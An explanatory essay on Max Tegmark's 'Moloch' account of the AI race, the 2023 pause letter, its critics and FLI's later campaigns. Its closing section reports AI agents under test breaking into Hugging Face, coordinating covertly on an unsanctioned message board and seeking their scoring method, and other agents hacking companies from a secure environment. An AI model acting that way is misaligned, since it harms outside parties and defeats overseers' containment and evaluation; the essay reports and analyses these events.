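# Max Tegmark and the Future of Life Institute on Moloch and the AI race

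## What does Tegmark mean when he says Moloch drives the AI race?

Max Tegmark is a Swedish American physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where his research group has worked on artificial intelligence (AI) safety since 2017. In 2014 he co-founded the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that campaigns on what it calls "extreme large-scale risks". According to a 2023 profile in Time, these include nuclear war and AI that outstrips human abilities. FLI became widely known in March 2023, when it published an open letter asking AI labs to pause for six months.

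Tegmark thinks the companies training the most capable AI models, often called frontier labs, are in a race that their own leaders consider dangerous but that no company can leave on its own. He calls the force behind the race Moloch, a name for competitive pressure that drives everyone to an outcome none of them wants. The name came to him through a poem and a blog post.

### From Ginsberg to game theory

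The Hebrew Bible condemns the sacrifice of children to Moloch, whom readers have usually taken to be a Canaanite god. Allen Ginsberg borrowed the name for the second part of *Howl* (1956). He opens it by asking what destroyed the minds of his friends and answers "Moloch" in line after line, applying the name to prisons, smokestacks, money, governments and war.

In *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, took the poem's question literally and asked who keeps things the way they are if nearly everyone dislikes them. He answered that nobody does. He calls the general case a multipolar trap. Several parties compete for some good, and one of them finds that it can get more by giving up something else they all value, such as leisure, clean water or safety. That party pulls ahead, and the rest copy it or drop out. In the end everyone has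 given up the other value without gaining an advantage over the others.

One of his examples is a lake with a thousand fish farms. Each farm would earn $1,000 a month in clean water, but its waste costs every farm on the lake $1 a month, so when they all pollute, nobody earns anything. A filter costs $300 a month, and if all the farms run one, each earns $700. A farmer who then switches his filter off earns $999 while his neighbours get $699. The neighbours switch theirs off too, and all the farms end up earning nothing again, even though every farmer could see this coming.

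Alexander collected ten such cases, including arms races, population growth that consumes every gain in food, and governments cutting taxes to lure business from one another. He thought that picturing the system as a demon makes it easier to notice that no agent is in charge.

The idea was circulating at FLI before Tegmark's best-known use of it. The Future of Life Institute's podcast episode *Liv Boeree on Moloch, Beauty Filters, Game Theory, Institutions, and AI* (2023) came out on March 16, days before the pause letter. The beauty filters in the title are software that retouches faces in photographs. When an influencer gains attention by using one, her rivals follow, and soon they all look equally retouched.

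### The argument in the Fridman interview

Tegmark made his case at length in April 2023 on episode 371 of the Lex Fridman Podcast, whose page links to Alexander's essay among the works mentioned. He said people have long fought Moloch, and gave overfishing as one example. A boat keeps all the extra fish it catches, but the entire fleet shares the damage to the stock. People have sometimes won such fights, for instance through arms control treaties.

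Tegmark said the trouble with AI began when its capabilities advanced faster than most researchers had expected, while work on safety and policy went slower. Much safety research was based on the assumption that poorly understood systems such as large language models would not reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all cognitive tasks at least as well as a human. Tegmark no longer thought that was a safe assumption. He was confident that if a company built AGI very soon, without understanding how it worked, the company would lose control of it.

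According to Tegmark, the people running the companies knew about the danger. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had both acknowledged great risks and talked about slowing down once things became frightening. But in a part of the interview that also circulates as *Connecting AI to the internet is a big mistake*, Tegmark said Moloch was "forcing them to go a little faster than they're comfortable with". He immediately explained that he meant commercial pressure.

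Tegmark used the example of a tobacco company to explain why a chief executive cannot simply refuse to race. If its boss decided to stop selling cigarettes, the shareholders would find another boss, and the company would go on selling them. According to Video Highlight's *Max Tegmark*, a summary of the whole conversation, AI executives likewise cannot hold out against their shareholders without outside pressure on every major developer at once. This is why Tegmark wanted a pause that covered the whole sector.

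Tegmark gave social media as an example of a race already lost. The companies' recommendation algorithms learned to provoke anger, which keeps people looking at the screen. A company that chose a "less creepy" algorithm would have lost advertising revenue to its competitors, so none did.

He then turned to the economy as a whole, arguing that pursuing profit works well for a while, but that an economy that optimises for nothing else eventually goes too far. He cited a colleague's mathematical proof that optimising for any one goal indefinitely ends up making things worse. The intuition is that any single goal leaves out some of what people care about, and a strong enough optimiser will sacrifice whatever is left out.

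Laws normally cover what the target leaves out. Tegmark replied that large firms also try to influence lawmakers, and he pointed to companies lobbying to keep their own models out of the European Union's AI Act. This is called regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it is meant to restrain. It was already an established theme of his, with its own chapter in *Max Tegmark on how a ‘put-up-or-shut-up’ resolution...* (Wiblin and Harris, 2022), an interview published nine months earlier.

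The last step in Tegmark's argument to Fridman was that the AI race is a "suicide race", not an arms race. If anyone's AI gets out of control, everyone loses, including whoever built it. He put it more bluntly the following month in The Lever's *The Race To Artificial Super Intelligence*, telling the journalist David Sirota that nobody would care whose AI had wiped them out. Grace (2022) had already used the phrase in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, four months before the Fridman interview, but in a more technical sense.

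In *The Hopium Wars*, an October 2024 essay against a race between the United States and China, Tegmark defines a suicide race as one in which both sides "lose massively if either one crosses the finish line". In an arms race, by contrast, the winner ends up better off than the loser. Calling the AI race a suicide race depends on the empirical premise that humanity is closer to building AGI than to knowing how to align or control it, which he states in the same essay and repeats in Epoch TV's *Max Tegmark* (2025). If the premise is false, and a careful winner could keep control, the race is an ordinary arms race, and finishing first is worth a great deal.

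### Two labs and a chance of catastrophe

A small example helps show how the parts of this argument fit together. The example is not Tegmark's, and its numbers are arbitrary.

Two labs each decide whether to pause or race. If both pause, each gets 3. If both race, each gets 2, because they spend heavily and neither gains an edge. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. Each lab therefore does better by racing whatever the other does, getting 4 instead of 3 if its rival pauses and 2 instead of 1 if its rival races. So both race and get 2, even though each would get 3 if both paused. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and it is a two-player version of the fish farm example.

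If any racing, by one lab or by both, carries a chance q of a catastrophe worth 0 to everyone, the payoffs from a joint pause stay at 3 and all the others are multiplied by 1 − q. Racing alone then brings 4(1 − q), which is more than 3 only if q is below 25%.

| One lab's expected payoff | No risk | q = 10% | q = 40% | q = 10%, penalty of 1 for racing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
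| It races, rival pauses | 4 | 3.6 | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| It pauses, rival races | 1 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Both race | 2 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 0.8 |

At q = 10% the labs are still in a prisoner's dilemma, but at q = 40% they are in an assurance game, where each lab prefers to pause if it is sure the other will too. Pausing then gives it a payoff of 3, against 2.4 for racing. A lab that expects its rival to race should still race, for a payoff of 1.2 against 0.6, because the danger is there either way and by pausing it would only lose market share.

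The last column shows the effect of an outside penalty. At q = 10%, a penalty of 1 for racing makes pausing the better choice whatever the rival does. If the rival pauses, pausing yields 3 and racing 2.6; if the rival races, pausing yields 0.9 and racing 0.8. A lab therefore has reason to pause even if it is neither altruistic nor especially worried.

Grace, a researcher who founded the group AI Impacts, had worked through a similar set of games. In hers, a player who builds AI loses 1 unit, a lone builder takes 10 from the other player, and doom makes everyone lose 10. In her suicide race, building always causes doom, so nobody has any reason to build, even if the other side is building. With a 50% chance of doom, a player should do whatever the other one does. When the chance is very low, the game turns back into an arms race and everyone builds. With her payoffs, the game changes at a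 45% and a 90% chance of doom, but she stresses that she made up the parameters. She wanted to show that people who say "race" usually haven't checked which of these games they are in.

In the two-lab example, a lab whose rival races does best by racing too, as long as the probability of catastrophe, q, is below 1. This result depends on the assumption that a second racer adds no danger. If the chance of catastrophe were 30% with one racer and 70% with two, a lab would do better to stay out even if its rival raced, with an expected payoff of 0.7 instead of 0.6.

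### Two claims that pull apart

Tegmark tends not to separate his claim that labs cannot stop, even when they see where the race is going, from his claim that nobody can win it. The second claim weakens the first. The fish farmers are trapped because each of them really does profit from switching off the filter. If winning the AI race ruins the winner too, labs have no such incentive to continue, and two labs that both understood this, and knew that the other did, could both stop without anyone forcing them.

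The tobacco comparison obscures a difference in what shareholders risk. A cigarette company's shareholders can grow rich while its customers die, but if a company lost control of a superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds humans at essentially all mental tasks, its shareholders would die with everyone else. If they believed this was coming, they would have no financial motive to sack a chief executive who tried to avoid it.

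Disagreement about the risk, or a lack of trust in one another, may explain why labs stay in a race that none of them can win.

When labs disagree about the risk, one complacent lab can be enough to make both race. Suppose that one lab puts q at 10% and the other at 40%. The first will race whatever the other does. The second knows this, so its best reply is to race too, even though it estimates an expected payoff of 1.2 from racing and 3 from a joint pause. Tegmark notes in *The Hopium Wars* that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and others who favour racing accept that smarter-than-human AI could take over, and differ from him only "in predicting that they will not lose control". People in that position see a dangerous race that they expect to win, so it is odd to describe them as seeing the trap and falling into it.

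Distrust works differently. In the assurance game, a lab should pause only if it thinks the chance that its rival will pause is above (1 − q)/3q. That threshold is 50% when q = 40% and 78% when q = 30%, so a lab that is fairly but not very confident in its rival will race, even though both see the danger and want to stop. This is the closest version to Tegmark's account. He told The Guardian in September 2023 that many corporate leaders had privately wanted a pause but were "trapped". However, this is his own report of private conversations, and an executive can tell a campaigner that he would stop if the others did without committing to anything.

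The two also reinforce each other. In a 2023 article for Time, Grace described the worry that if a safer lab pauses, a more reckless one may end up controlling the future. A lab that thinks this way considers its own AI less dangerous than its rival's. Several labs can believe this about one another at the same time, but they cannot all be right.

Grace doubts that racing is the right reply even then. In one of her models, a player divides its effort between speed and safety, and half the value of its safety work carries over to an opponent that puts everything into speed. Unaligned AGI has only a 7% chance of causing doom, plus a 7% chance of locking in something mediocre. The player's best course is to put everything into safety and give up any chance of finishing first, even though these odds intuitively favor racing. Making the likely winner half-safe is worth more than the lost chance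 of winning. This result depends on the carry-over and would not hold if the rival ignored other people's safety research. In *AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026), she returns to the theme and concedes that the point is hard to get across when everyone involved says they are racing and is visibly going fast. But their speed only shows what they believe about the payoffs, and they could be wrong.

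This leaves Tegmark with a narrower but more useful claim than the one he made to Fridman. Labs can be stuck in a race that would be bad for all of them, provided that some doubt the danger or that they cannot verify what the others are doing. Persuasion and verification, as well as penalties, might then get them out. Tegmark's own practice fits this claim better than his talk of a trick that no one can resist. In the Lever interview he rejected the idea that the outcome is inevitable and asked why anyone should "surrender to Moloch". He also called it a delusion that the first to build AGI would conquer the rest of the planet and rule happily ever after. He would have little reason to argue against that delusion if beliefs did not affect the race.

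### Is Moloch just capitalism?

In *Why do people who worry about the existential risks of AGI refuse...* (2023), the sociologist Mark Carrigan objected that Tegmark, in the Fridman interview, used a figure from folklore to explain firms competing for profit when he could have used political economy, or even ordinary economics. Carrigan wrote that Tegmark sometimes seemed to use Moloch as a synonym for capitalist competition, but at other times used it in an "actively mystical way" that turned the destructive motives of actual people into the influence of a malign force. As evidence, he cited a line from the interview about Moloch tricking us so cleverly that "even though we see the trick we still have no choice".

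Tegmark does talk about capitalism in the interview, contrary to Carrigan's charge that he refuses to. He uses the phrase "the capitalist Moloch", and most of his argument concerns shareholders, advertising revenue, lobbying and an economy that optimises only for profit. Without the demon, it would still be a fairly conventional account of market failure.

"Capitalism" would also be too narrow a name for the whole thing. In a passage reproduced in *Metaphysical Demons in Organizational Theory*, a set of slides on Alexander's essay, he grants that capitalism is "definitely a piece of it, even a big piece" but says that it does not quite fit. Two governments racing each other to a weapon are not competing for profit. Tegmark uses the word Moloch for states as well, and in the Lever interview he blamed Moloch for setting countries against each other in pointless geopolitical contests. The term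 is convenient for a race that involves both companies and countries, but it can mislead, because shareholders and foreign governments are different obstacles, and removing one does not remove the other.

Carrigan's complaint about motives is stronger. Discussing social media with Fridman, Tegmark said that we point fingers at other humans "but it's really Moloch" and the algorithms, and that people behave well or badly depending on their situation. This is a reasonable corrective to the idea that villains run the labs, and it may have been tactful, since Tegmark wanted the labs' executives to agree to a pause. But companies help create their own situations. A firm that lobbies for an exemption from a safety law is working to keep the pressure on itself and its rivals, and Tegmark himself says, in his account of regulatory capture, that large firms do this. It is hard to claim both that executives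 are victims of the race and that their companies spend money to prevent anyone from stopping it, at least without specifying which executives and when.

By October 2024, Tegmark was blaming the AI companies himself. *The Hopium Wars* likens their assurances to those of firms that sold tobacco, asbestos and leaded gasoline. It also says that any company claiming to have a secret plan for controlling AGI is lying, because a company that expected to lose the race would want its competitors to have the plan.

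## What did the 2023 pause letter ask for, and what did it achieve?

FLI dated its letter March 22, 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, and the letter became public a week later. FLI's staff wrote it after consulting the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the heads of several non-profits. The other signatories first heard of it when FLI asked them to sign, according to its *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023).

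The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) gives the same diagnosis that Tegmark gave Fridman a few weeks later, though it doesn't use the word Moloch. FLI wrote that AI labs were in an "out-of-control race" to build digital minds that not even their creators could understand or reliably control. It asked whether people should let machines fill their information channels with propaganda, take over all the jobs, and eventually outnumber and replace humans. It argued that "unelected tech leaders" should not make these decisions.

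FLI also used OpenAI's own words to argue for the pause. OpenAI had written that at some point it might be important to get independent review before training new systems, and for the most advanced projects to limit how fast they increased their computing power. FLI replied that "that point is now."

### The terms of the pause

FLI called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, immediately and for at least six months. FLI wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and to include "all key actors". If the labs could not arrange one quickly, the letter said, governments should impose a moratorium. Companies could keep selling the models they already had, and most AI research could continue.

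During the pause, the labs and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, and outside experts would audit them. The protocols were meant to ensure that any system following them was "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". As a precedent, FLI cited principles from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, but these set a much weaker standard, requiring only that AI systems pose no "unreasonable safety risk".

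FLI also wanted developers to help governments build lasting institutions. Its list included new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks for AI-generated media, audits, liability for harm, public money for safety research, and institutions to deal with the economic and political disruption AI would cause.

Three weeks later, the Future of Life Institute's *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023) turned most of this list into seven recommendations. Independent auditors would have to certify powerful general-purpose systems before companies deployed them. Organisations would get access to large amounts of computing power only after a full risk assessment, and AI chips would carry software that alerted regulators to unauthorised training runs. Each country would set up an AI agency. Developers of general-purpose systems would be strictly liable for harm, so victims would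 not have to prove negligence. The other recommendations covered model leaks, safety research, and labelling AI-generated content.

Only the rule on computing power would directly control training, which the letter was meant to stop. Liability would work more like the outside penalty in the two-lab example, because FLI wanted it to make carelessness expensive enough to change which choices were profitable.

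### Why a letter, and why six months?

In the Fridman interview, Tegmark said the letter, which had no legal force, was meant to work by putting public pressure on all the companies at once. That pressure would give willing executives time to agree on safety requirements, which would then become rules for everyone, as happened with seat belts in cars. He said FLI had chosen six months to answer the objection that Chinese companies would catch up, since they could not do so in that time.

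A letter does not change anyone's payoffs, except perhaps by embarrassing those who ignore it. If the labs were in a prisoner's dilemma, each would still do better by racing. But in an assurance game, where each lab would rather stop if the others did too, a public call can help by giving them all the same date and terms. The plan therefore relied on the labs' leaders already wanting to stop. FLI believed they did, and wrote in its FAQ that a public commitment by all the labs would relieve the competitive pressure.

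The labs would also have needed a way to check on one another. FLI made verification a condition of the pause, but the letter did not explain how it would work. The chip monitoring in FLI's policy paper was a possible method, but governments could not have built such a system in time for an immediate pause, so the labs would largely have had to trust one another during the first pause.

The six-month limit also had drawbacks. FLI conceded that governments might not be able to carry out its recommendations in that time, though it thought a pause would "hold the moving target still" while they started. A lab could also have spent the six months buying chips and preparing data for a larger training run, since the letter asked for a pause only in training.

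FLI's main precedent was the 1975 Asilomar conference. Biologists had voluntarily halted some experiments with recombinant DNA, and at Asilomar they agreed on rules for such research. This shows that researchers can pause their own work and resume it under agreed rules, but these were mostly academic scientists, with far less money at stake than companies competing to sell AI.

### No lab paused

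Kahn (2023) reported in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign* that more than 1,100 people had signed the letter by March 29. The total had passed 30,000 by September, according to the Future of Life Institute (FLI) in *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023), and FLI's page showed 31,810 on August 3, 2026. A figure of over 50,000 from spring 2023 also circulates, but it may include names that FLI had not checked. Someone had shared the letter on social media before its release, and people had added false signatures.

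No lab announced the pause. Two days after the letter became public, Fortune (2023) reported that an interviewer had asked Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, why he couldn't simply email his engineers and tell them to stop. Pichai wondered what that would achieve if others carried on, and said there was "no way to do this effectively without getting governments involved".

More surprisingly, Sam Altman said at an MIT event on April 13 that OpenAI was not training a successor to GPT-4, as SiliconANGLE (2023) reported. In May he told the US Senate that the company had no plans to start within the next six months, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5 is "nowhere close," says OpenAI chief Sam Altman* (2023). If OpenAI kept to this, it went without training GPT-5 for nearly all of the period FLI wanted the pause to cover. But OpenAI could change its plans, no outsider could verify them, and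 Altman's statements left open what else the company was training. Meanwhile, Google was preparing a new model called Gemini.

At the end of May, the Future of Life Institute (2023) saw "no hint of a pause, or even a slowdown" and thought competition had intensified.

### Did anyone expect it to work?

In September 2023, Tegmark told Semafor that he had never expected an immediate pause (Albergotti, 2023, *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact*). He said his key goal had been to "legitimize" a conversation that people were avoiding for fear of being called Luddites. He told The Guardian that the letter had been a success, with more impact than he had anticipated.

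This doubt may have been sincere rather than an excuse after the fact. FLI had described a pause by the racing companies as its "central hope" in March, but people can hope for something they don't expect. Other signatories were just as doubtful. Fortune (2023) reported that Elon Musk said in June he "didn't think anyone would actually agree to the pause" and had wanted to put his view on record.

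The best evidence on the other signatories comes from *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023), a course project by two MIT students who emailed 143 early signatories, received 37 contributions and spoke to 21 of the respondents. Almost none had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, and most did not share the letter's apocalyptic fears. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line". They had signed to get the attention of developers, regulators or the public, and they all thought AI development was moving too fast. The sample is small, and the people who replied may not be typical, but it shows that some people signed the letter without endorsing its argument.

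The letter brought FLI attention, but its effect on policy is harder to judge. Tegmark credited it with a political awakening that included US Senate hearings and a global summit on AI safety in Britain that November. On the day the letter became public, the British government published plans that promised to avoid "heavy-handed legislation", as GBH reported, so its interest in AI risk does seem to have grown over the following months. But the evidence that the letter caused this is mostly timing. ChatGPT was already making AI a political subject, and in May the Center for AI Safety published its own widely signed warning. The European Union had been negotiating its AI Act since well before the letter.

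Anthony Aguirre, another of FLI's co-founders, reviewed the results after a year in *The Pause Letter* (2024). He welcomed the AI Act, President Biden's executive order on AI and the declaration that 28 countries signed at the British summit. However, the companies had sped up, and the most powerful systems were still largely ungoverned. He concluded that the labs had shown "their primary commitment is to speed and their own competitive advantage", and that safety would have to come from outside the labs.

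Tegmark had been much kinder to the executives six months earlier. In an MIT Technology Review interview, reposted as AIPressRoom's *Six months on from the “pause” letter*, he said Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei were very concerned but knew they could not pause alone. Tegmark and Aguirre both wanted governments to step in. Tegmark thought this would free executives who wanted to stop, while Aguirre thought it would restrain companies that did not want to.

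By then Tegmark was also asking for a longer pause, telling The Guardian that developers should not build more powerful models until those models could meet agreed safety standards, however long that took. The six-month limit had been chosen to avoid the China objection, and a pause with no end date brings that objection back. Tegmark responded to it in Semafor, saying that the Chinese Communist Party would not let a company build a superintelligence that could overthrow it.

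### The critics

Some of the sharpest criticism came from researchers whom FLI had cited in support. The letter's first reference is to "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. In a joint statement on March 31, the four agreed with some of FLI's recommendations, including watermarking, but said that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them (quoted in Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*). They thought the talk of "powerful digital minds" drew attention to imagined risks. *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published by DAIR, the research institute that Gebru founded, describes the harms as present ones that result from "the acts of people and corporations". The four wanted regulation to focus on transparency,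 accountability and exploitative labour practices.

FLI replied that it was also deeply concerned about present harms, and that working on one set of problems did not rule out working on the other. Tegmark added that infighting helped big technology companies to "divide and conquer" their critics. The reply is a fair description of FLI's work, which included support for the AI Act, but a less fair defence of the letter. The letter mentions propaganda and lost jobs, but not discrimination or the treatment of workers who help build AI systems. FLI's policy paper, published after the criticism, mentions discrimination in its opening paragraph.

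The disagreement about responsibility is harder to settle by adding topics to a list. Like Carrigan, the four authors wanted to hold particular people and companies accountable, which is more difficult when a letter describes the race as beyond anyone's control.

Altman agreed with parts of the letter but said it was "missing most technical nuance about where we need the pause". Mitchell made a similar point in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, saying it was unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4. FLI's answer was to use the amount of computation in a training run as a proxy for a system's power and to set a threshold, but it did not propose a number. Without one, a lab could have trained almost anything and said that it was complying. The criticism was right, but it does not explain why OpenAI stayed out, since Altman could have suggested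 a threshold himself. Six weeks later he signed the Center for AI Safety's warning, a single sentence with no technical detail.

Critics accused Musk of hypocrisy. eNCA's *Elon Musk forms X.AI artificial intelligence company* reported in April that he had registered X.AI in Nevada on March 9, before the letter was published, though people often say he founded the company after signing. He was also an adviser to FLI, and his foundation was one of its major donors. A pause would have done him little harm, because his new company had no model near GPT-4's level, and it would have held back the competitors he needed to catch. Tegmark said that Musk wanted a pause but felt he had to "stay in the game" until there was one. A player in an assurance game would behave this way, but so would a businessman who wanted his rivals to stop.

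### Trapped, or unconvinced?

Tegmark told The Guardian that the labs had kept going because of a "race to the bottom", in which each company drops a safeguard because its rivals may drop theirs. Pichai's answer fits this well, since he cited other companies' behaviour as his reason for not stopping. Benjamin Kuipers, a computer scientist who had signed the letter, likewise told the MIT students that the companies did not trust one another to pause.

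A simpler explanation is that the labs did not think the next models were dangerous enough to justify stopping. Goudarzi (2023) reported that Altman and Hassabis both signed the Center for AI Safety's statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. That is consistent with this explanation, because a person can believe that AI may one day cause extinction and still think that a somewhat better GPT-4 will not. The letter asked for an immediate pause at a particular level of capability, while the statement left open when AI would become dangerous and what to do about it.

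When MIT Technology Review asked Tegmark how he knew the executives meant well, he said he had known them for years and could "sense it". In the Semafor interview he also described their motives in a way that is closer to the simpler explanation. He compared the companies to drivers speeding towards a cliff in fog, with a lot of money just off the edge. He said many of them think that when they get there they will gain enough power to turn around and stop everyone behind them, which implies that they expect to win.

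The failure of the pause is little help in choosing between these accounts, because even the letter's supporters had predicted it. Whether the labs offered to pause is more informative. A company that wanted to stop, and kept going only because of its rivals, could have said publicly that it would pause if certain named competitors did the same, and carried on as before if they refused. Neither Pichai nor Altman made such an offer in 2023, though lab leaders would call for a slowdown three years later. Tegmark could reply that even a conditional offer might have alarmed shareholders.

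That reply is weaker for OpenAI, because Altman said it was not training GPT-5 anyway. OpenAI could have turned its existing plans into a six-month commitment, let outsiders check it, and challenged Google to match it. OpenAI would have lost some flexibility, but it would have tested whether Google was trapped in the race or simply wanted to go ahead.

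## What has FLI asked governments to do since, and why laws?

In the pause letter, FLI asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs could not agree on one. Six months later, it was relying on governments to act. In recommendations for Britain's AI safety summit, the Future of Life Institute (2023) wrote that the race "has only accelerated" and that no company had developed the shared safety protocols FLI wanted. Most of what FLI has asked for since then would bind companies by law.

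A law can change what a company gains by racing, as the penalty does in the two-lab example, and it can assure each company that its rivals face the same limits.

### From licences to a ban

FLI made its next proposal in *AI Licensing for a Better Future* (2023), an October 25 letter to eight members of Congress, four from each party. It wrote the letter with Encode Justice, a youth-led group that campaigns on AI. The two groups backed a "tiered federal licensing regime" similar to one that Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, had proposed. Under licensing, a company must show a regulator that a system is safe before building or releasing it. In a tiered regime, riskier systems face stricter requirements. The groups also rejected the "false choice" between present harms and future catastrophes, which was a better answer to the pause letter's critics than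 the pause letter had offered.

Tegmark still wants licensing, which he compares to the regulation of medicines. *MIT professor says AI risks are uniting Bernie Sanders, Steve Bannon* (Cirrone, 2026) reported that he wants an "FDA for AI". The US Food and Drug Administration keeps a new drug off the market until its maker has shown that it is safe and effective. Drug makers can show this with clinical trials, but nobody has an equivalent test to show that a very capable AI system will stay under control. A regulator that applied the standard strictly might therefore have to refuse every application for the most capable systems, which would amount to a ban.

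Two years later, FLI openly asked for a ban with its one-sentence *Statement on Superintelligence*, published on October 22, 2025. The signatories want governments to prohibit work on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and the public is strongly in favour. FLI reported more than 15,000 signatures that day, and the Center for AI Safety put the total above 50,000 later in the autumn. By July 2026 the total had reached 71,390, including 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō, which is more than twice as many signatures as the pause letter has.

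The pause letter had asked for at least six months, whereas the prohibition has no set length and ends only when both conditions are met. Even a superintelligence that scientists agreed was safe would remain illegal if the public did not want it. Stuart Russell, who signed, said the proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a requirement for adequate safety measures. His description is fair to the condition about safety but leaves out the one about public support.

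FLI released a poll with the statement to show that the public was on its side. The launch announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026; now dated March 2026 on FLI's website), reports that 64% of Americans thought superintelligence should wait until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. Only 5% supported the status quo of unregulated development. Tegmark used the second figure to claim that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". The poll doesn't support this, and the 64% figure is the relevant one, because people who reject unregulated development may be undecided about superintelligence or may be happy with a race under some rules.

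A ban on superintelligence is also hard to enforce by itself, since nobody can tell in advance which training run would produce it, so governments would need rules that apply earlier. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which FLI launched on March 4, proposes some among its 33 principles. It repeats the prohibition and adds that companies must not design AI systems to replicate themselves, improve themselves autonomously or resist being shut down. Highly autonomous systems would need independent review before development if it is not obvious that people can control them. Executives would face criminal penalties for systems that cause catastrophic harm.

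Much of the declaration has little to do with the race and covers children's attachment to chatbots, the labelling of AI-generated content, privacy and addiction. This gives more people a reason to sign. The signatories include 908 individuals and 313 organisations, among them Yoshua Bengio and the AI executive Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind. FLI was meanwhile spending up to $8 million on an advertising campaign, Protect What's Human, which the Future of Life Institute (2026) said was running in five states.

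### The AI Safety Index

While it campaigned for laws, FLI also tried to pressure companies directly by grading them. It has published four editions of its *AI Safety Index* since late 2024. In the latest (2026), seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance, and information sharing. FLI's staff gathered the evidence from public documents, news reports, and a survey that five of the companies answered. The experts graded against fixed standards, not on a curve, and each decided how much weight to give the indicators within an area. FLI then averaged their grades.

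Fortune (2025) reported that in the December 2025 edition, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a C+ or a C and the other five companies got a D or D-. The table compares those grades with the July 2026 results and with the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) from summer 2025.

| Company | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 | Existential safety, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
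| Anthropic | C+ (2.64) | C+ | C+ (2.66) | D+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.10) | C+ | C (2.28) | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C- (1.76) | C | C (2.01) | D |
| Meta | D (1.06) | D | D+ (1.32) | F |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | F (0.62) | D | D- (0.88) | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | not graded | D- | D- (0.87) | F |
| xAI | D (1.23) | D | F (0.65) | F |
| DeepSeek | F (0.37) | D | F (0.47) | F |
| Mistral | not graded | not graded | F (0.33) | F |

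The reviewers' most useful finding about the race was that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached certain danger thresholds, and that some of them now made a pause depend on what competitors did. This is what a race to the bottom would look like, but a company that simply found its pledge too expensive could also blame its competitors, and the index provides no way to distinguish the two.

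The grades don't measure how fast a company is racing. Anthropic has the best overall grade, yet in November 2026 Tegmark called it "the most guilty of all the AI companies" in pursuing recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. His remark appears in FLI's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026). Both judgments could be right, because a company can publish more about its safety work than its rivals do and still be racing faster than they are.

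The reviewers also share much of FLI's outlook. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) noted that several are prominent advocates with serious concerns about advanced AI. FLI had consulted one of the seven reviewers, Russell, on the pause letter, and another, Sneha Revanur, founded Encode Justice. One of the 37 indicators is whether a company has endorsed FLI's Statement on Superintelligence. This indicator alone has little effect on a grade, but it rewards companies for agreeing with FLI, which publishes the index. Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the method penalises companies that release their models for others to modify.

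FLI hopes that comparable grades will create enough reputational pressure to offset the rewards for cutting corners. In the two-lab example, this would be a small penalty for racing. There is little sign so far that it is working. Anthropic's score rose by 0.02 in a year, while xAI's fell by almost half, though FLI also changed some of the indicators. Tegmark told Axios that the survey was affecting companies' "internal discussions", and he took responses from more than half of them as a sign that they care. But five companies had also answered in December, and xAI has since stopped.

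### The Hugging Face break-in

FLI's reviewers, who had evidence only up to June 3, 2026, gave OpenAI the highest marks for risk assessment. The following month, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how OpenAI was scoring the test. *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic's agents had also hacked into companies from a supposedly secure internal environment, and that members of Congress demanded urgent action.

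FLI made the break-in part of its case for regulation. In September, as world leaders discussed AI at the United Nations, Aguirre (2026) wrote in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* that the companies had "already lost control of their products, which are escaping containment and committing crimes". Aguirre is now FLI's president and chief executive. Tegmark, who was president when the Statement on Superintelligence came out, is its chair.

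The break-in is good evidence that a leading lab could not contain its own agents, and that other people can suffer the consequences. It is weaker evidence about the race, because a lab with no competitors could also run a careless test. To connect the break-in to the race, FLI would have to show that OpenAI had neglected containment to keep up with a competitor.

### Four demands

In the same statement, Aguirre asked every country to adopt four measures immediately. They would affect a company's reasons to race in different ways.

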